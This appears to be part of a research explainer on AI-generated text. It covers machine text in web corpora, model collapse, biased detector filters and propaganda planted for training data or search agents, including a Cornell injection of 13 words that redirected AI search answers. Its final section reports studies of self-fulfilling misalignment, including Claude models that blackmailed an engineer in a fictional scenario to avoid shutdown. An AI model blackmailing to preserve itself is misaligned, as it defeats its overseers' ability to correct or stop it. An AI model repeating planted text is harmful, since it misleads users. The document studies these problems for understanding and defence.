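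A study could start by sorting posts about a few specific disputes, such as a state AI bill or a local data centre, by the position they take. It would need to exclude posts that openly quote a chatbot. In the r/politics study, a typical example of a comment with a low human score begins by saying that what follows is ChatGPT's opinion of what Republicans should do. In debates about AI, people often paste a chatbot's answer to mock it or to make a point. A detector would correctly flag these posts as machine-written, but the people posting them aren't hiding their use of a chatbot.

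The researchers next need to measure the detector's errors separately for each side, as in any comparison of two parties. Suppose that models wrote 2% of the posts against a bill and 4% of those in favour, and that the detector has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It would flag 2.1% of the posts against and 3.7% of those in favour, and about 1,700 posts from each side would be enough to detect this gap four times out of five. To estimate each side's false-positive rate to within 0.2 points, the researchers would need nearly 5,000 human-written posts per side.

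Old posts would supply only some of these, because people argued less about AI before ChatGPT, and about different questions. The researchers could also pay people to write new posts without a model. To see whether the debate about AI is unusual, they could run the same detector on posts from the same weeks about an unrelated dispute, such as a tax or a housing plan.

Finally, the study would have to connect posts to people. The researchers could write to a random sample of the authors and ask whether they hold the opinion in their post and whether they used a chatbot. Many would not answer, and the operators of fake accounts would lie, but a group of accounts that never responded and shared one position would be worth investigating. Comparing the posts with a representative poll on the same bill from the same week would show how far they differ from public opinion, and whether removing the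 flagged posts narrows the gap.

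## What happens when future models are trained on this text?

Language models learn largely from text on the public web, and part of that text now comes from earlier models. Developers often build training sets from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that has scanned the web regularly since 2008. Two research teams measured the machine-written share of its pages in 2026, and one estimate was more than twice the other.

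### How much machine text is in the supply

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 scans between January 2019 and August 2026. After correcting for detector errors, it estimated that 23.6% of pages in the last scan contained text that a model had generated or edited (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Across many versions of the statistical model, the estimate stayed between 22.3% and 24.2% whenever the model let both the machine-written share change over time and the detectors' error rates shift after 2021.

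In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 scans. They flagged 10% of the pages from July 2026.

| Pages | Web study, August 2026 | Pew, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 32.8% | 10% (July) |
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% (first half) |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% (first half) |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% (first half) |
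| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% (first half) |

The web study's figures for domains cover all languages, so the fairest comparison is the English row, which shows a threefold gap. Both studies used the same archive and the same open version of Pangram's detector, but the web study also used Binoculars for English pages.

Part of the gap comes from which pages each study counted. The web study included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which were 58% of the pages in the archive. If 58% of English pages also qualified, and people wrote everything on the rest, 32.8% of the qualifying pages would be 19% of all English pages. The researchers estimate that the detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages. They describe this range as bracketing Pew's 10%, but the whole range is above 10%.

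The rest of the gap probably comes from how the teams ran the detector. It flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022 in the web study but only about 1% in the Pew Research Center's study, so Pew's version was evidently stricter and would also have missed more machine text. Pew chose its cutoff to match the results of Pangram's commercial model and reported the flagged share without correcting it.

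The two studies' estimates are closer for recent pages. Pew flagged 35% of the pages in the July scan that had a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a date, and those may not be typical, but old pages clearly lower the overall figure.

A model's training data depends on which pages its developer picks. In the web study, machine text appeared on 11.6% of pages from the most widely linked sites and 27.5% of pages from the least linked, so a corpus that favours well-known institutions would contain less of it. Neither study provides much evidence about political posts, because Common Crawl can't reach pages behind logins, and a comment thread counts as one page. Developers also get posts in other ways, such as through Reddit's licensing deals with Google and OpenAI.

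### Model collapse

Researchers worry that models trained on the output of earlier models will get worse with each generation, a problem called model collapse. Definitions vary. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes a decline in performance as developers use more generated data over time. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its errors are much larger than they would be after training on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a model could be better than its predecessor and still have collapsed, if the same amount of human text would have improved it much more.

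A bell curve is simple enough to show how this happens. It has two parameters, its mean and its variance, which measures how widely the values spread. Suppose a first "model" estimates both from 100 numbers drawn from the original distribution, a second model estimates them from 100 numbers that the first one generates, and so on. The standard estimate of variance averages the squared distances from the sample's own mean. Those distances are on average slightly smaller than the distances from the true mean, by a factor of 99/100. After $g$ generations of $n$ samples, the expected variance is

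$$E[\sigma_g^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{g}\sigma_0^2$$

With 100 samples per generation, the average variance after 50 generations is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61% of the original. Most chains of models lose more than this, because a few gain variance and raise the average. Half of all chains end with less than about 37%. The mean also drifts, typically by about 0.6 of the original standard deviation.

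The loss depends heavily on what else goes into the training sample. The table gives the expected variance, as a share of the original, under four rules.

| What each generation learns from | After 50 generations | After 500 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers from the previous model | 61% | 0.7% |
| 100 numbers, on average 1 of them real | 74% | 66% |
| 100 numbers, on average 10 of them real | 95% | 95% |
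| All earlier numbers, plus 100 from the latest model | 98% | 98% |

In the last row, the first model learns from 100 real numbers, and all the data stays in the pool. After 50 generations, real numbers make up only 2% of the pool, yet the pool has lost almost no variance. Each new batch is a smaller share of the pool than the one before, so each generation's errors matter less.

Larger samples also slow the loss. With 10,000 numbers per generation, 99.5% of the variance would remain after 50 generations. But even a very large corpus contains some things only a few times. Suppose that five documents in a million express a view, and that each model writes a million new documents to train the next. The probability that each new document expresses the view is the view's frequency in that model's training data. The number of documents expressing the view will vary by chance between generations,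 and if it reaches zero, the view can't return. The chance that it disappears within ten generations is about 42%. For a view that starts in 100 documents, the chance is practically zero.

Language models behave similarly when they are trained only on each other's output. Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in a 2024 *Nature* paper. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their finding, models sample rare events and unusual wording less often, so each generation loses more of them, until the output becomes repetitive.

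*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, argues that this result depends on replacing the old data. When they instead added each model's output to the real data, as in the last row of the table, collapse did not occur. They left some cases for later work, including adding new real data in every generation and having people choose which outputs to keep, both of which happen on the web.

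Later work adds conditions to both results. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Barzilai and Shamir that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions, and a 2026 finding that biased selection of samples can speed up collapse. Researchers seem to disagree about how much real data is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% makes a difference, while *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small fixed shares are not enough and concludes that models need more human data than earlier work implied. The bell curve example suggests that both can be right, since 1% real data stops the variance from falling towards zero but still leaves it a third below its original value.

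New text on the web mostly adds to older text rather than replacing it, and billions of pages from before 2022 remain available. Companies have also deliberately trained models on generated text for years, and their models have kept improving, though they select and check that text more carefully than text scraped from the web. A general breakdown therefore looks unlikely. A more realistic concern is that models will lose rare material, which in political text could mean minority opinions and unusual ways of arguing.

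### Narrower opinions and a narrower style

Suppose opinions on a tax follow a bell curve, with 4.6% of people more than two standard deviations from the centre. If a chain of models kept the centre in place but reduced the variance to 61% of its original value, only about 1% of the opinions it produced would fall beyond those same points. Someone who asked the last model what people think about the tax would hear much less about either extreme.

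Opinions on the real web may narrow more slowly than this. A person who asks a chatbot for a post against cutting the 14 bus has already chosen the opinion, however unusual, and only needs the model to word it. The risk is greater when people let the model decide what to argue. In the analysis of the congressional record described earlier, Decker found that machine-written texts were more socially progressive than human ones within each party. If that slant is common in machine-written political text, later models will be trained on more text that has it.

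Style seems to be changing already. Bestvater and colleagues counted typical chatbot habits on pages published after ChatGPT's release:

| Uses per 10,000 words | First half of 2023 | First half of 2024 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Words that models favour, such as "delve" and "pivotal" | 11.9 | 25.7 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" and similar contrasts | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

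The favoured words had more than doubled in frequency by early 2024 and then levelled off, while em dashes became more common only later. Newer models may write differently, or people may have started deleting the best-known words. Either way, a model trained on the 2026 web will encounter these patterns more often than one trained on the 2023 web, and will be more likely to treat them as normal English. Later training, which teaches a model how to answer users, could still remove them from its writing.

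### Filters that inherit the detector's mistakes

A developer could try to keep machine text out of the training corpus by deleting every page that a detector flags. Suppose 32.8% of the English pages in a corpus are machine-written, and the detector catches 72.5% of machine text and wrongly flags 4.5% of human pages, as the web study measured for the open Pangram model. About 12% of the remaining pages would still be machine-written.

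The filter deletes some kinds of human-written pages more often than others. On pages from before 2022, the open detector flagged 7.9% of English pages from the most widely linked sites and 2.5% to 2.7% from the least linked. Its false-positive rate on bilingual pages was 28.5%, about ten times that of Binoculars. A corpus filtered with the open detector would lose many human-written pages that mix English with another language, which might include local news for immigrant communities and official notices in two languages. Some of the pages counted as bilingual may only have a menu or footer in a second language.

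Filtering out political comments flagged as machine-written could change the balance between parties. With the false-positive rates RAIDAR had on the two Reddit forums in Dutta and colleagues' audit, a corpus with equal numbers of human comments from each party would become 48% Democratic and 52% Republican. If each new corpus began with the balance of the last filtered one and the filter's bias stayed the same, the Democratic share would fall to about 40% after five rounds. Biased selection of this kind can speed up collapse.

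Filters would also miss many of the posts a developer would most want to exclude, because operators of coordinated accounts can fine-tune a model to evade most detectors, as the Canadian study found.

Deleting everything published since 2022 would avoid these errors, but it would leave the model without information about later elections, wars or laws. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a way to find generated text in training data, notes that earlier studies of collapse offer no procedure for judging an unlabelled corpus. Developers could also remove text that carries their own watermarks, but this would leave the gaps described in the section on watermarks.

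### Propaganda written for models to absorb

Someone who wants to influence what people read could also try to influence the models that will answer people's questions. A cheap way to try is to publish large amounts of text so that it ends up in a training corpus. The Pravda network is suspected of doing this. It is a group of pro-Russian websites that publish huge numbers of articles in many languages and seem to have few human readers. The operators of the Acutus news site may have had the same aim when they invited AI companies' crawlers.

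A campaign would have to write a great deal of text to make up even 1% of a large training corpus. For a corpus of 500 billion tokens, that is five billion tokens, or more than 80 million posts of 60 tokens each. A campaign publishing 2,700 posts a day would need over 80 years to write them. Companies also usually remove duplicate pages before training, although a language model can word the same claim differently each time.

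Planted text can influence a model more easily on a narrow subject. If a corpus contains only 40 pages about a state AI bill, 20 planted articles would make up a third of the text about it. A claim that no one else has written about is even easier to plant, because nothing in the corpus contradicts it.

Manipulating a chatbot that searches the web is a different and much quicker technique. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports that researchers at Cornell University changed the answers of AI search agents with as few as 13 words of text. They took a comment about food in Austin and added a sentence recommending a particular restaurant, and the agent repeated the recommendation with a link to the discussion. They inserted the text into the material the agents retrieved and posted nothing on Reddit, so the experiment didn't test whether the text would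 get past moderators.

These agents cited user-generated sites in about half of all queries. One of the researchers, Tingwei Zhang, said the models treat a random Reddit comment almost the same as a government website. The examples were advertisements, but a political campaign could try the same method with questions voters are likely to ask.

The two techniques need different remedies. If a moderator deletes a planted comment, a search agent can no longer find it, but a model that learned the claim in training keeps it until the company retrains or corrects the model. A chatbot that repeats a Pravda article could have got the claim from its training or from a web search. Asking the same question with web search switched off helps to show which, since a false claim that remains must come from the model itself, and one that disappears probably came from the search results.

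### Do stories about misbehaving AI make models misbehave?

The debate about AI is part of the training text. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alex Turner (TurnTrout) suggested that models might learn to misbehave from text that predicts they will. This idea, known as self-fulfilling misalignment, depends on how developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the "persona selection" account, in which a model learns many characters during pretraining, its first and largest stage of training, and later training picks out and refines one of them as the assistant. If most of the AI characters in the text are schemers, the assistant may start out closer to a schemer.

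Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of terms to remove pages about AI, roughly 9% of the corpus. Two more models got the ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents, such as news articles and science fiction passages. One of these models got documents in which AIs behaved badly in difficult situations, and the other got documents in which they behaved well.

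The researchers then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of invented situations, each with one good and one bad option. In one, the assistant designs its successor and can secretly make it loyal to itself. The table shows how often the models chose the bad option before any further training.

| Training text | Questions that the added documents were based on | Other questions |
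|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Pages about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker than the evidence that good ones help. Random choice would give the bad option half the time, so a rise from 45% to 51% may only mean that the model had no preference. The added stories about misbehaving AIs also made no difference on questions they were not based on. Removing the pages about AI had a larger effect, and on both sets of questions, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI pushes models towards the bad option. But Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so some of the difference could be chance.

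Later training weakened the effects and reversed one of them. The researchers trained all four models to follow instructions, using the same examples, some of them about safety. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The model trained on text about misbehaving AIs now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. They caution that their models are far smaller than commercial ones and that choosing between two written options is a crude test of behaviour.

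OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, repeated the idea with a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. Its researchers trained one copy on 230,000 good examples from the documents by Tice and colleagues, trained another on 230,000 bad ones, and left a third unchanged. All three were then trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. On the original questions, the models ranked as expected, but the differences were smaller. In conversations, the two models trained on the documents scored about the same on most tests, and neither scored below the unchanged model. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as impossible coding tasks that give it an opportunity to cheat, the three did not differ significantly on average. The researchers raise the possibility that reading about AI safety matters more than whether the AIs in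 the text behave well.

Anthropic's experiments gave the idea more support. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied older Claude models that sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. After they trained a model on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and stories about AIs that behave well, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail. Another model misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits the theory that it was falling back on what it had learned about AI characters in general. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that science fiction is the source, but they did not test this by removing it from the training data.

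The two companies' results may differ because they used different kinds of text. Anthropic's documents described the values and character it wanted, while OpenAI's stories showed specific choices in specific situations. The amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference, because OpenAI used 340 million tokens, and 14 million tokens of stories were enough to lower misbehaviour in one Anthropic experiment. Both companies found that a model's starting expectations about AI can be changed, but only Anthropic found a clear benefit in tests unlike the training text.

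The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* inspired one of the test questions used by Tice and colleagues, disagrees with people who think writers should avoid publishing stories about dangerous AI. It argues that the web already contains thousands of stories about good and bad AIs, so one more makes very little difference, and that getting people to think about the future of AI does far more good. If the effect turned out to matter, companies could leave such text out of their training data.

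The results support this for individual writers. Tice and colleagues added about 7.4 million documents about misbehaving AIs to move the answers by six points. But language models wrote those documents, and anyone who wanted to fill the web with a particular picture of AI could use them to write as many posts. Companies would not need to find and delete all of those posts, because Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good examples in only the last 1% of pretraining. After later training, the model that saw good examples only in that last 1% chose the bad option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had seen them throughout.
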